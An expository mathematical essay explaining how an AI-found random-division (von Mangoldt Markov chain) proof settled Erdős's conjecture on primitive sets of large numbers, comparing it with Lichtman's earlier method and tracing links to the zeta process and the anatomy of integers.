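In light of these formulas, Tao remarked that the AI was in some sense "lucky" to have found "the one approach that actually worked". He compared it with his own work on the Collatz problem, which concerns repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing an odd n by 3n + 1. He had built a nearly invariant weight there too, but it depended on n in a complicated way involving powers of 3, which was the main reason his paper was so difficult. He called it a minor miracle that the weight for the von Mangoldt chain does not depend at all on the arithmetic of n.

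A reply on Bloom's website, apparently by Sawin (its author mentions "the ν I wrote down"), said that the success of the von Mangoldt chain was not exactly luck. If a weight depends only on size, so does its inflow under this chain, as we saw for 1/(n log n). It is therefore self-consistent for an invariant weight to ignore how n factorizes. For the prime-only rule, an invariant weight must satisfy

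ν(n) = sum of ((v_p(n) + 1) log p/log(np)) ν(np) over all primes p.

Here v_p(n) appears on the right-hand side, so even if the initial weight depends only on the size of n, the weight after one step depends on the prime factors of n.

For example, the inflows to 1021 and 1024 are both about 92% of the weight 1/(n log n) under the von Mangoldt chain, but about 87% and 128% under the prime-only rule. Most of the extra inflow to 1024 comes from 2048, which always moves to 1024 under the prime-only rule but only one time in eleven under the von Mangoldt chain.

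The effect is much greater for the rule that removes each *distinct* prime factor with equal probability. Tao noted that this rule appears implicitly elsewhere in number theory but does not come close to preserving 1/(n log n). Near 10^100, the inflow to a prime is almost three times its weight, while the inflow to a product of ten large primes is about half its weight.

### One rule, many invariant weights

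The reply also pointed out that each of these rules has many invariant weights. Tao had assumed in his remark that ν_P was the only one for the prime-only rule, and was puzzled that removing primes one at a time should make repeated primes less common.

The squarefree weight ν_sf, extended to be 0 at numbers that are not squarefree, is an example. The von Mangoldt chain also preserves this weight. Squarefree numbers receive the correct inflow from their squarefree multiples, and other numbers receive nothing because none of their multiples is squarefree. So ν_Λ, ν_sf and any average of the two are all invariant for this chain.

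More generally, we can put mass on very large numbers in any pattern and let the steps carry it down to smaller ones. Some features of the pattern fade, but others survive however large the starting numbers are. The factor 1/v_p(n)! is one that survives. It comes from the form Barreto chose for the weight to get an explicit formula, and the step probabilities do not require it. The reply suggested that applying the prime-only step repeatedly to 1/(n log n) should lead to another invariant weight, close to 1/(n log n) but perhaps with no elegant formula.

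Tao agreed and said that this resolved the paradox. A typical large number has few repeated primes, so the two rules nearly coincide and 1/(n log n) should be nearly invariant under both. The exceptions still matter to a proof that needs an exact weight, because a primitive set may consist entirely of them. According to the reply, the bound depends on the *smallest* value of n log n × ν(n) over the numbers in question, so any dependence on the factors of n tends to weaken it.

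Alexeev and colleagues repair the prime-only rule for odd numbers by multiplying the weight v_p(n) log p of each prime p by p/(p − 2), which is 3 for p = 3 but only about 1.02 for p = 101. The chain then tends to remove small primes earlier. For instance, from 3^k times a large prime, it is more likely to remove a 3 first, so less mass arrives at 3^k directly. This is enough to make 1/(n log n) sub-invariant on the odd numbers. The repair cannot include the prime 2, because p − 2 would be 0.

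For the conjecture about large numbers, however, the prime-only rule needs no repair. The flow-network argument allows the inflow to exceed the weight, as long as the excesses above x have a small total. Under the prime-only rule, the excess at n is at most

(1/(n log² n)) × (sum of v_p(n) (log p)/p over all primes p dividing n).

At a high power of 2 this is about half the weight, but high powers of 2 are rare. The sum in brackets averages about 0.755 over all integers, so the excesses at all n ≥ x add up to at most about 0.755/log x. The repeated primes increase the flow crossing below x by at most a similar amount, so again f(A) ≤ 1 + O(1/log x).

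So the von Mangoldt chain was not the only rule that could have worked, although it gives by far the cleanest proof. The reply still expressed a suspicion that the model found it partly by luck, given AI's record on similar problems at the time. Ten further runs of GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem provide more direct evidence about the role of luck.

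## The earlier method and why specialists stayed with it

The record of 1.399 that stood until April 2026 was based on an idea in Erdős's 1935 paper. Erdős assigned each member of a primitive set a share of the integers so that no two shares overlapped. Specialists were still refining this idea almost ninety years later.

### Erdős's argument

Each integer greater than 1 has a list of prime factors, written in increasing order with repeats. The list for 12 is 2, 2, 3, and the list for 60 is 2, 2, 3, 5. For each member a of a primitive set, let L_a be the set of numbers whose list begins with the whole list of a. These are the products ab for which every prime factor of b is at least P⁺(a), the largest prime factor of a. For example, L_6 consists of 6 times each positive odd number, so it contains 6, 18 and 30 but not 12, whose list begins 2, 2.

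If a number n belonged to both L_a and L_a′ for two members a and a′, the lists of a and a′ would each be the start of the list of n. The shorter would then be the start of the longer, so one member would divide the other. This cannot happen in a primitive set, so the sets L_a do not overlap.

The multiples of a make up 1/a of all integers. To get L_a, we keep only the multiples ab for which b has no prime factor below P⁺(a). Each prime p below P⁺(a) eliminates a proportion 1/p of the remaining choices of b. Hence

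density of L_a = (1/a) × product of (1 − 1/p) over all primes p < P⁺(a).

The density is 1/12 for a = 6, 1/30 for a = 10 and 1/45 for a = 15. The sets do not overlap, so their densities add up to at most 1.

To get from densities to Erdős sums, we need another theorem of Mertens, which estimates the product of (1 − 1/p) over the primes below y as e^(−γ)/log y when y is large. The density of L_a is therefore about e^(−γ)/(a log P⁺(a)). Since P⁺(a) is at most a,

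1/(a log a) ≤ 1/(a log P⁺(a)) ≈ e^γ × density of L_a.

Adding over all members of A gives f(A) ≤ e^γ + o(1) for primitive sets of large numbers, where e^γ ≈ 1.781.

Proving a bound this good for every primitive set took much longer, because Mertens' estimate is inaccurate for small primes. *The Erdős conjecture for primitive sets* (Lichtman and Pomerance, 2018) gives the history. Erdős and Zhang used the original argument to prove a bound of 2.886, which Robin lowered to 2.77. Erdős and Zhang then proved 1.84 by another method. Clark soon claimed a bound of e^γ, but Lichtman and Pomerance found his brief argument incomplete and proved the bound themselves.

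### The Mertens chain

Alexeev and colleagues observe that much of this earlier work implicitly uses a Markov chain, which they call the Mertens chain. At each step, the chain divides the current number by its largest prime factor with probability 1, so from 60 it always goes to 12, then 4, then 2, then 1. Each step deletes the last prime in the list, so the chain started at n passes through a exactly when n belongs to L_a.

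Only the starting point can be random. If we choose it uniformly from the integers up to N, the probability of hitting a is the share of those integers that belong to L_a. As N grows, this share tends to the density of L_a, so the hitting probability is

h(a) = (1/a) × product of (1 − 1/p) over all primes p < P⁺(a).

We can also get this formula by running the chain upward from 1. The upward chain multiplies n by a prime p ≥ P⁺(n) with probability

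(1/p) × product of (1 − 1/p′) over all primes p′ with P⁺(n) ≤ p′ < p.

From 1, where every prime is available, this is the density of the integers whose smallest prime factor is p. The only route to 12 is 1 → 2 → 4 → 12, and its steps have probabilities 1/2, 1/2 and 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Their product is 1/24, which agrees with the formula for h(12). In general, the factors 1/p multiply to 1/n, and the ranges of p′ in successive steps join up to cover all the primes below P⁺(n). (In his blog post on the paper by Alexeev and colleagues, Tao leaves out the factor 1/n.)

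For this chain, the constant e^γ is M, the largest ratio of the weight 1/(n log n) to the hitting probability. Four numbers near 1,000 show how much that ratio varies.

| n | Prime factors | Weight 1/(n log n) | Hitting probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1009 | 1009 | 0.000143 | 0.000080 | 1.79 |
| 1010 | 2, 5, 101 | 0.000143 | 0.000119 | 1.20 |
| 1001 | 7, 11, 13 | 0.000145 | 0.000208 | 0.70 |
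| 1024 | 2 (ten times) | 0.000141 | 0.000977 | 0.14 |

The numbers 1024 and 1009 have almost equal weights, but the Mertens chain hits 1024 about twelve times as often. Every multiple of 1024 leads down to 1024, whereas a multiple of 1009 leads down to 1009 only if it has no prime factor smaller than 1009. The extra hits at 1024 don't help, because M depends on the numbers that the chain hits too rarely.

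For numbers with a large P⁺(n), the ratio is close to e^γ × log P⁺(n)/log n, so it is near its maximum when a single prime accounts for almost all of log n. The obstacle to a better bound is composites such as 2r or 15r, where r is a prime far larger than the rest of the number. Primes themselves are not an obstacle, because those above x have a total weight of only about 1/log x.

The loss is easy to calculate for products of exactly k primes, because the upward chain adds one prime at a time and so hits exactly one of them. Their hitting probabilities therefore sum to 1, and Erdős's argument bounds their Erdős sum by about e^γ, although the sum is actually close to 1. At the product where the chain lands, log P⁺(n)/log n must then average about e^(−γ) ≈ 0.561, compared with 0.624 for a randomly chosen large integer. This is the bias Tao describes in his post, where repeatedly dividing by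 the largest prime factor tends to select numbers whose largest prime factor is smaller than usual.

The same bias prevents the Mertens chain from preserving the weight 1/(n log n). If P⁺(n) is large, the inflow to n is about log(1 + log n/log P⁺(n)) times the weight of n. The inflow is about 69% of the weight for a large prime and about 240% for a product of ten large primes of similar size. The von Mangoldt chain would give both numbers an inflow close to 100%.

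### Sets for which e^γ is the right answer

Erdős's argument requires only that the sets L_a do not overlap, which is a weaker condition than primitivity. It holds whenever no member's list of primes is the start of another's. Lichtman named such sets L-primitive, where L stands for "lexicographic". The set {303, 606} is L-primitive, since the lists are 3, 101 and 2, 3, 101, but it isn't primitive, because 606 is twice 303.

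Lichtman proved that, for L-primitive sets of numbers at least x, the largest possible Erdős sum tends to e^γ as x grows. The upward Mertens chain gives a quick way to see why. The chain starts at 1 and stops at the first number n ≥ x whose largest prime is greater than the tenth power of the product of all its other primes. By Bovey's 1977 theorem, about 5.6% of the prime factors of a typical large integer are this much larger than the product of the smaller ones, so the chain stops with probability 1.

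Let B be the set of numbers where it can stop. Each number has only one route to it, so no stopping point lies on the route to another, and B is L-primitive. The hitting probabilities over B add to 1. For each member b, log b is at most 1.1 × log P⁺(b), so the weight of b is at least about e^γ/1.1 times its hitting probability. The Erdős sum of B is therefore at least about 1.62. If we replace the tenth power with ever higher powers, the sum approaches e^γ.

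No proof that relies only on L-primitivity can therefore give a limiting bound below e^γ. Alexeev and colleagues write in a footnote that, in retrospect, this helps explain the advantage of moving to the von Mangoldt chain. The conjecture about the primes also fails for L-primitive sets. Lichtman showed that their Erdős sums can reach about 1.805, compared with 1.6366 for the primes.

### Using the second-largest prime

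To go below e^γ, Lichtman had to use more of the restrictions that primitivity imposes. Suppose A contains 303 = 3 × 101. Erdős's argument sets aside L_303, the numbers whose lists begin 3, 101. But primitivity also excludes 1515 = 3 × 5 × 101 and all its multiples from A, and none of these numbers are in L_303. The Mertens chain goes from 1515 to 15 and then to 3, so it skips 303 even though 303 divides 1515.

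Lichtman found a way to count some of this unused room. Each composite member of A can be written as a = mr, where r is its largest prime factor. Let s be the largest prime factor of m. Suppose that, for some fixed v between 0 and 1, every member satisfies m < r^v, so r is always larger than m. Let c be 1 or any product of primes p with s ≤ p < s^(1/√v). Lichtman proved that the sets L_ac, for all members a and all these multipliers c, do not overlap.

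For v = 1/4, the number 303 qualifies because 3 is less than 101^(1/4) ≈ 3.17. The permitted primes lie between 3 and 9, so c can be any product of 3s, 5s and 7s. We can therefore set aside L_303, and also L_909, L_1515, L_2121 and so on.

The proof that they do not overlap compares lists again. If L_ac and L_a′c′ overlap, one of the two lists begins the other, say the list of a′c′ begins that of ac. The list of ac consists of the primes of m, then those of c, and finally r. There are three places where the list of a′c′ could end:

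- If it ends among the primes of m, then a′ divides a, which primitivity rules out.
- If it ends among the primes of c, its last prime r′ is less than s^(1/√v). But r′ dominates a′ and is therefore greater than the 1/√v power of the prime just before it in the list, which is at least s. These two statements contradict each other.
- If it ends at r, the two products are equal and r′ = r. Either m divides m′ or m′ divides m, so one of a and a′ divides the other. By primitivity a = a′, and then c = c′.

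The square root comes from the second case. The largest prime of a′ exceeds the 1/v power of its second-largest prime, and this gap must leave room for the primes of c′ and keep r′ out of the range of c. Splitting 1/v into two factors of 1/√v does both. Lichtman remarks that a larger exponent would improve the final bound, but this argument doesn't allow one.

Since c does not change the largest prime, L_ac has density h(a)/c. The sum of 1/c over the permitted multipliers is the product of 1/(1 − 1/p) over the permitted primes, which is about 1/√v by Mertens' theorem. For 303 it is 3/2 × 5/4 × 7/6 = 2.19, close to the predicted value of 2. So the members of A together use about 1/√v times as much room as in Erdős's argument. The total room is still 1, and hence

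sum of h(a) over all a in A ≤ √v, approximately.

Members with m < r^(1/4) can therefore account for only about half of the available hitting probability, and members with m < r^(1/100) for only about a tenth.

Members with larger v matter less, because the weight of a number with m = r^v is about e^γ h(a)/(1 + v). In the worst case, the hitting probability is as concentrated on small v as the bound √v allows. Its density at v is then the derivative 1/(2√v), and it has all been used up by v = 1. The bound e^γ therefore improves by a factor of

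∫ 1/(2√v (1 + v)) dv, with v running from 0 to 1, = arctan 1 = π/4,

which gives the limiting bound e^γ π/4 ≈ 1.399.

This bound is below 1.6366. Together with careful estimates for small numbers, it let Lichtman prove that the primes have the largest Erdős sum of any primitive set. For sets of large numbers, the bound was still about 40% too high.

### From two primes to k

The obvious next step was to use the third-largest prime factor, then the fourth and so on. Lichtman wrote on Bloom's website that he had long had this idea. By repeating his construction k times, he could associate a nested sequence of L-primitive sets with the original primitive set and so use the k largest prime factors of its members.

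The difficulty was in the last calculation, which finds the worst case. When the method uses only the second-largest prime, there is one parameter v and one constraint, and the worst case is clearly the smallest v the constraint permits. Lichtman found that the general version becomes an optimization problem about a k-dimensional integral, which he described as quite complicated. He had periodically asked Noam Brown at OpenAI about it, and more recently Freddie Manners at Google DeepMind, with mixed results for small k. He compared the problem to a Gordian knot, and the new proof avoids it instead of solving it.

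The von Mangoldt chain avoids the calculation because it does not rank prime factors by size. From 1515 it goes to 15 with probability 0.630, to 303 with probability 0.220 and to 505 with probability 0.150. It therefore accounts for 303 dividing 1515 from the start, regardless of where 5 ranks among the prime factors.

### Explanations for the long stall

Tao told Scientific American that the people who had looked at the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". He said that everyone had started with a standard sequence of moves, and he described "some kind of mental block". Lichtman also compared the situation to a chess opening. According to the Chinese report *AI领走埃尔德什100美元赏金！44页顶刊没解的题，它一页纸答出* (新智元, 2026), he said that everyone working on primitive sets since 1935 had become used to the same opening move and, as a result, had overlooked a technical possibility that had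 been in plain view for ninety years.

Neither remark identifies what was wrong with the move. Tao made a first attempt at this on Bloom's website, writing that earlier papers had begun by transferring the problem to a continuous setting, while the AI runs had stayed with discrete mathematics.

Another commenter objected that this did not match the literature. Gorodetsky, Lichtman and Wong do estimate a sum by a k-fold integral, but only for the products of exactly k primes, where their result is better than anything the Markov chain method gives. Erdős's own argument is discrete, since it divides the integers below some large N among the members of a finite primitive set. The commenter considered Lichtman's argument discrete too, and thought the old approach was in some sense *too* discrete, because it worked with partitions of sets of numbers when it should have worked with functions on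 numbers.

The two methods treat the number 30 differently when the primitive set is {6, 10, 15}. Erdős's argument counts 30 only toward 6, because the prime factors of 30 in increasing order, 2, 3, 5, begin with the prime factors of 6, which are 2, 3. The von Mangoldt chain splits the mass at 30 among 6, 10 and 15.

Tao then restated his point as a distinction between "Archimedean" information, the size of a number, and "arithmetic" information, its prime factors. Earlier arguments tracked the size of n and a single arithmetic statistic, its largest prime factor, and either continuous or discrete methods can handle these two quantities. The von Mangoldt approach involves all the prime factors. Lichtman replied that this was exactly what he had been thinking, in different language, and cited his L-primitive sets, which capture only the information in the largest prime.

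A theorem supports this version of the explanation, since the true answer for L-primitive sets is e^γ. But it explains only why the method stopped short of 1, not why people kept using it. Lichtman knew that the other primes mattered. He planned to use the k largest primes, and suggested that letting k grow might recover all the arithmetic information. But he had no way to use many primes at once without a separate parameter for each.

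The published record supports the idea of a blind spot. Lubell used random chains to bound antichains in 1966, and a 1986 theorem of Stanley implies that such a proof must exist if the bound is true. Lichtman's own paper describes primitive sets as antichains under divisibility and introduces divisibility chains as the dual notion. It also defines "L-divisibility chains", in which each number's list of primes is the beginning of the next number's list. The upward Mertens chain produces sequences of this kind, but Lichtman used these chains for a different problem, finding long divisibility chains inside large sets of integers.

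The constant e^γ had appeared there too. In 1966 Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi found chains, but believed that chains longer by a factor of e^γ were possible. Lichtman's refinement did not remove this factor. In hindsight, the same unexplained constant in two related problems suggests that both arguments were losing something in the same place.

The claim that "everyone" started in the same way is less certain. Erdős and Zhang used another method to get their bound of 1.84. Lichtman also discusses a strategy based on writing f(A) as the integral over t > 1 of the sum of a^(−t) over a in A. If the primes maximized that sum for every t, they would also maximize f(A), but they do so only for t above about 1.1403. These attempts mainly addressed the conjecture about the primes, not sets of large numbers, but they show that specialists looked beyond Erdős's argument.

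Specialists also returned to the earlier method because it kept working. Erdős used it to prove his theorem in 1935, and Lichtman and Pomerance used it to obtain the bound e^γ. Four years after that, using one more prime was enough to settle the best-known conjecture in the subject. After that success, a mathematician would naturally try a third prime before looking for a new method.

Hardly anyone seems to have worked on the 1968 conjecture for its first fifty years. Lichtman wrote in 2022 that not much had been proved toward it until very recently. Lack of effort does not explain the years that followed. Lichtman spent seven years on the problem, according to 新智元, and was still consulting people at two AI companies about it. In 2022 he told Quanta Magazine that the conjecture about the primes had been his "constant companion for the past four years".

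Still, the recent papers come from a small group, and Lichtman wrote or co-wrote most of them. When only a handful of people work on a problem, a shared habit is enough to make them miss an alternative, even without a deep psychological barrier. Nearly all of GPT-5.4 Pro's later runs started from a random divisibility chain, which suggests that this alternative was not hard to find for a solver not already committed to Erdős's argument.

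The limit on Erdős's argument is the best-supported part of this account because it is a theorem. The rest relies on what Tao and Lichtman said after they had seen the solution, when the right first move was obvious. Neither has described anyone considering random division earlier and dropping it, so the most likely explanation is that nobody in this small group tried it, and that a productive older method gave them little reason to.

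### A similar case: Erdős problem #119

In July 2026, GPT-5.6, another OpenAI model, settled a problem whose difficulty mathematicians had also overestimated. Take an infinite sequence of points z₁, z₂, ... on the unit circle in the complex plane, and let M_n be the largest absolute value of (z − z₁)(z − z₂)...(z − z_n) for z on the circle. For any single n, evenly spaced points make M_n equal to 2. But no sequence has its first n points evenly spaced for every n, so M_n must sometimes exceed 2.

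In 1957 Erdős asked three questions about how large:

- Is M_n unbounded? Wagner proved in 1980 that it is.
- Is there a c > 0 for which M_n exceeds n^c infinitely often? József Beck proved this in 1991, in a 44-page paper in the *Annals of Mathematics*.
- Is there a c > 0 for which M₁ + M₂ + ... + M_n exceeds n^(1+c) for all large n? Erdős offered $100 for an answer.

A positive answer to the last question implies Beck's theorem, because if the sum is that large, at least one of its n terms must exceed n^c. GPT-5.6, prompted by a mathematician named Korsky, proved it in one page.

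新智元 places this result alongside the proof about primitive sets and reports Bloom's comments on it. Bloom said that the result's proof used only simple techniques from harmonic analysis, and that the problem was much easier than people had thought. The decisive step shifts the convolution of a nonnegative function by 1, which makes an awkward expression smooth. The general strategy, estimating the norm of an operator through inner products, is among the most common in analysis. Bloom said that Beck's paper contains many important and interesting ideas, and he was surprised that this problem does not need them.

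In both cases, a short proof with standard tools replaced a longer argument that gave a weaker result. Lichtman's argument had a known weakness, the factor e^γ, and a known plan for reducing it. Beck's paper, by contrast, fully answered the question it addressed, but its length may have made the remaining question look harder than it was. We know about these two misjudgments because a model solved the problems, so we can infer little from them about how many other open problems have short proofs that everyone has missed.

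Bloom has offered a different explanation for a third result from the same month, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is about fifty years old and concerns covering every edge of a network exactly twice with closed loops. Bloom called the proof short and elementary and thought someone could have found it in the 1980s. He guessed that the key step contains a small, counterintuitive twist. A person, he suggested, would try the natural version, see it fail and give up, having never expected the problem to be that easy, while a model would keep trying small variations until one worked.

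That explanation fits the primitive set problem less well. Lichtman's first attempt had partly succeeded, and he spent years trying to extend it. Nothing in the record suggests that he or anyone else had tried a simple random chain and seen it fail.

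## The link between the anatomy of integers and Markov processes

Number theorists had used random division before, though apparently not on primitive sets. Tao wrote on the forum of the Erdős problems website that the AI-generated paper had "inadvertently highlighted a tighter connection" between the theory of Markov processes and the anatomy of integers than the literature had made explicit. The anatomy of integers is the study of how the prime factors of a typical large integer are distributed. Tao added that, in retrospect, the literature contained scattered hints and precursors of the connection. In his view, the link would be "a meaningful contribution to the anatomy of integers" that goes well beyond this one problem.

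The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* calls this a "previously undescribed connection", which leaves out the precursors and presents a difference of degree as a first discovery. heise online's *Creative solution* uses "closer connection", which is nearer to Tao's wording.

The model made this link inadvertently. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, Castelvecchi (2026) reports that Tao said the model solved the problem in the language in which Erdős and his coauthors had posed it, and established the link with probability only implicitly. People made most of the link explicit in the following weeks by interpreting this proof and later proofs by the same model.

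### How many prime factors a large number has

In 1917, G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan proved that almost every large integer n has close to log log n prime factors, a typical result in the anatomy of integers. A prime p divides one in every p integers, so the average number of distinct primes dividing an integer near n is about the sum of 1/p over all primes up to n. This sum is close to log log n + 0.26, which is 5.7 near 10^100. Hardy and Ramanujan showed that large deviations from this average are rare.

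The von Mangoldt chain suggests where the double logarithm comes from. One step from a typical n multiplies log n by a roughly uniform random number U between 0 and 1. This lowers log log n by about 1 on average, because −log U has mean about 1. The chain should therefore take about log log n steps to get from n down to 1, and nearly all of these steps remove a single prime.

This argument is loose because the steps from any particular n are far from uniform. A continuous-time version of the chain, which Tao and his coauthors call the zeta process, makes the argument precise.

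### Building the zeta process

The process uses the zeta distribution. For each s > 1, this is the law of a random integer Z_s that equals n with probability

1/(ζ(s) n^s).

At s = 2, Z_s is 1 with probability 0.61 and rarely large. As s falls toward 1, the probability shifts to larger numbers. Bogachev, Nuermaimaiti and Voss (2026) note in *Exact Sampling of Almost Surely Finite Sequences of Independent Events* that the average of log Z_s is −ζ′(s)/ζ(s), which behaves like 1/(s − 1) near s = 1. At s = 1.01 the average is about 99.4, the logarithm of a 44-digit number.

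The prime factors of Z_s are independent, which makes this distribution much easier to handle than a uniform choice of integer. Z_s is a multiple of m with probability 1/m^s, because summing 1/(mk)^s over all k gives ζ(s)/m^s. So p^k divides Z_s with probability 1/p^(ks), and these probabilities multiply for powers of different primes. Bogachev and colleagues credit this observation to Solomon Golomb in 1970.

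So far, each s has a separate random integer Z_s. These integers can be defined together by giving every prime p an infinite row of clocks. Each clock rings once, independently of all the others, at an exponentially distributed time with rate log p, so that time is at least s with probability p^(−s). The exponent of p in Z_s is the number of clocks in the row for p that come before the first one to have rung before time s. The exponent is at least k exactly when none of the first k clocks has rung before time s, which has probability p^(−ks), as the zeta distribution requires.

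The same clocks define Z_s for every s, so its exponents never increase as s increases. Therefore Z_t divides Z_s whenever s < t, and the zeta-distributed variables Z_s form a single random divisibility chain.

Suppose that the clocks for 2 ring at times 1.9, 2.6, 1.3 and 0.8, those for 3 at 1.5 and 0.4, and those for 5 at 1.2 and 0.7, and that the first clock for every other prime rings before 1.1. At s = 1.1, the first three clocks for 2 and the first clocks for 3 and 5 have not yet rung, so Z_s = 2³ × 3 × 5 = 120. The number then shrinks as follows.

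| Time s | Clock that rings | Change in Z_s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | first clock for 5 | 120 → 24 |
| 1.3 | third clock for 2 | 24 → 12 |
| 1.5 | first clock for 3 | 12 → 4 |
| 1.9 | first clock for 2 | 4 → 1 |

The last step removes both remaining 2s at once, because the count along the row now stops at the first clock. The second clock for 2 still rings at 2.6, but this has no effect.

### Why its jumps form the von Mangoldt chain

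An exponential clock is memoryless. If a clock for p has not rung by time s, the probability that it rings in the next short interval of length ds is about log p × ds, whatever s is.

Suppose Z_s = n and p divides n exactly a times. Then the first a clocks for p have not yet rung. If the i-th clock rings next, the exponent drops from a to i − 1, which divides n by p^(a−i+1). As i runs from 1 to a, this factor takes each of the values p, p², ..., p^a once. The process therefore divides n by q at rate Λ(q) for every divisor q, and the total rate is log n by the von Mangoldt identity.

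The process waits at n for an average time of 1/log n, then moves to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n. If we ignore the waiting times, its successive values form the von Mangoldt chain. In the stick picture, each piece of the stick corresponds to a clock whose rate is the length of the piece. Large numbers decay quickly, with an average wait of 0.0043 at 10^100 compared with 1.44 at 2.

### The exact weight as a probability

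The zeta process also explains the formula for the exact weight ν_Λ. The process visits a number n > 1 if and only if it leaves n at some time, and it can leave n only once. At time s it is at n with probability 1/(ζ(s)n^s), and if it is there, it leaves within the next interval ds with probability log n × ds. Adding up over all times gives

probability of visiting n = ∫ log n/(ζ(s) n^s) ds, with s running from 1 to infinity,

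which is ν_Λ(n).

This weight is a hitting probability of the chain, so it automatically satisfies the balance equation. We therefore don't need the integration by parts we used earlier to verify that it is invariant. The conjecture then follows as in the second proof.

### Running the process upward

If s decreases from infinity, the process starts at 1 and grows without limit. Tao considered the rules for this direction a little messier, because they depend on s. They are still quite simple. To get the rate of moving up from n to nq, we multiply the downward rate Λ(q) by the ratio of the probabilities of being at nq and at n:

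Λ(q) × (1/(nq)^s)/(1/n^s) = Λ(q)/q^s.

This rate does not depend on n, so new factors arrive at random regardless of which factors are already present. The number of jumps by the time s falls to a given value therefore follows a Poisson distribution, the standard law for counting independent rare events. Its mean is the integral of −ζ′/ζ from s to infinity, which is log ζ(s). At s = 1.01, the mean is 4.61. For comparison, a number whose logarithm is 99.4 has a log log of 4.60.

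The Hardy-Ramanujan law follows for these random integers. The number of jumps lies between the number of distinct primes dividing Z_s and the number of its prime factors counted with repeats, and these two counts differ by less than 0.78 on average. A Poisson variable with large mean λ usually differs from λ by at most a few multiples of √λ. So when s is close to 1, Z_s usually has close to log(1/(s − 1)) prime factors. This is close to log log Z_s, because log Z_s is usually of order 1/(s − 1).

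Tao derived the average slightly differently, from the fact that the expected number of distinct primes changes at a rate of about log Z_s. He also expected the process to explain the Erdős-Kac theorem, by which the deviations from log log n follow a bell curve, but had not worked out the details. For zeta-distributed integers, the details follow from the Poisson count, because a Poisson distribution with a large mean is close to a bell curve.

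Neither result needs the full process, however. At a single value of s, the number of distinct primes dividing Z_s is a sum of independent yes-or-no variables, so the usual limit theorems apply. The process explains these laws but does not make them much easier to prove.

### Breaking a stick at random

The sizes of the prime factors test the link better, because they depend on the individual steps of the chain. If n has prime factors p₁, p₂, ..., listed with repeats, the fractions log p₁/log n, log p₂/log n, ... add up to 1. In 1972 Patrick Billingsley showed that, for a random integer n up to x, the distribution of these fractions in decreasing order approaches the Poisson-Dirichlet law as x grows.

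*Attenuated Poisson Dirichlet approximations for divisibility configurations* (2026), which studies similar random integers, recalls a simple construction of this limiting law. We break a uniformly random fraction off a stick of length 1, then a uniformly random fraction off what remains, and continue forever. The lengths of the pieces, sorted from longest to shortest, follow the Poisson-Dirichlet law. On average, the longest piece has length 0.624, the second 0.210 and the third 0.088. The largest prime factor of a random 1,000-digit number therefore has about 624 digits on average, and the second largest about 210.

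Tao sketched on Bloom's website how the zeta process leads to the same construction. When the process moves from n to m = n/q, it breaks the fraction log q/log n off the stick. To see why this fraction is nearly uniform, consider all the ways in which the process could start at a number n of a given size and then divide by q. Since n = mq, the probability of such a pair is proportional to

(Λ(q)/q) × (1/m),

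apart from factors that depend only on the size of n. By Mertens' theorem, the values Λ(q)/q are spread evenly on the logarithmic scale, and so are the values 1/m. Every way of dividing log n between q and m is therefore about equally likely.

The number m that remains is again random, with weight 1/m among numbers of its size. The next fraction is then nearly uniform too, and nearly independent of the first. If F(n) stands for the list of fractions belonging to n, each step gives

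F(n) ≈ the fraction log q/log n, together with (1 − log q/log n) × F(m).

The relation is only approximate because q may be a higher power of a prime, but this becomes negligible for large n.

Tao follows the process from s = 1 + σ to s = 1 + Tσ, where T is large and σ is far smaller than 1/T. The typical logarithm shrinks from about 1/σ to about 1/(Tσ), which takes about log T steps and leaves about 1/T of the stick's length. As σ tends to 0 and T slowly grows, this remainder vanishes, and the pieces broken off have the Poisson-Dirichlet distribution.

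A single step is enough to derive an equation for smooth numbers, which are numbers without large prime factors. Let ρ(u) be the limiting probability that no prime factor of n exceeds n^(1/u). If the first fraction broken off is v, then v must be at most 1/u, and the remaining number must have no prime factor above the same limit. This gives

ρ(u) = ∫ ρ(u(1 − v)) dv, with v running from 0 to 1/u,

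where ρ(u) = 1 for u ≤ 1. This is the equation for the Dickman function, which number theorists have used since 1930. For u = 2 the solution is 1 − log 2, so about 31% of large numbers have no prime factor above their square root.

These arguments prove less than the classical theorems. They give results in terms of Dirichlet density, which is the limit, as s tends to 1, of the probability that Z_s belongs to a given set. Billingsley's theorem is about the proportion of integers up to x. A set can have a Dirichlet density even when this proportion has no limit. For example, the proportion of integers up to x whose first digit is 1 keeps swinging between about 1/9 and 5/9 as x grows, but the Dirichlet density of these integers is about 0.301.

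Tao pointed out that a theorem of Hardy and Littlewood converts Dirichlet density into logarithmic density without extra work. Logarithmic density gives each n up to x a weight of 1/n. Reaching ordinary proportions would also require precise information about the size of Z_s, and he warned that the calculations become somewhat involved.

### Which parts were already known

The closest precursor is Peter Donnelly and Geoffrey Grimmett's direct probabilistic proof of Billingsley's theorem, which *Tilting Billingsley's model toward a giant prime* (2026) describes. They listed the prime factors of a random integer in "size-biased" order, which means choosing one prime factor at random with probability proportional to its logarithm, setting it aside, and choosing again from the rest in the same way.

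That is the prime-only rule that Tao asked about on Bloom's website. Donnelly and Grimmett published their proof in 1993, so for typical integers, random division with logarithmic weights and its stick-breaking limit had been in the literature for more than thirty years. They used it to describe the factors of a random integer, whereas a proof about primitive sets requires the probability of landing on each particular n.

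Another random division rule is implicit in the Ramaré identity, a tool for studying multiplicative functions on short intervals. For a function f on the positive integers whose values have a convergent sum,

sum of f(n) over all n = f(1) + sum of f(pm)/ω(pm) over all primes p and all m ≥ 1,

where ω(n) is the number of distinct primes dividing n. Each n > 1 appears on the right once for every prime dividing it, each time with a share of 1/ω(n). The term for 30, for instance, splits into three equal parts, one for each of the quotients 15, 10 and 6. These shares are the step probabilities of the rule that removes a distinct prime factor uniformly at random. Having noticed this, Tao remarked that Markov processes on divisors seem to be "secretly present" in much of analytic number theory.

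In 1966, Lubell connected random chains with antichains, but for subsets of a finite set rather than for integers. Richard Arratia, Andrew Barbour and others had already used the random integers Z_s, one value of s at a time, to match the prime factors of large random integers with the Poisson-Dirichlet law.

The zeta process uses a technique for prime factors that Krishna Athreya and Samuel Karlin used for urns in 1968. They studied random draws of balls from an urn by giving each ball its own exponential clock. The order of the draws keeps the same distribution, but the balls become independent, which simplifies the calculations.

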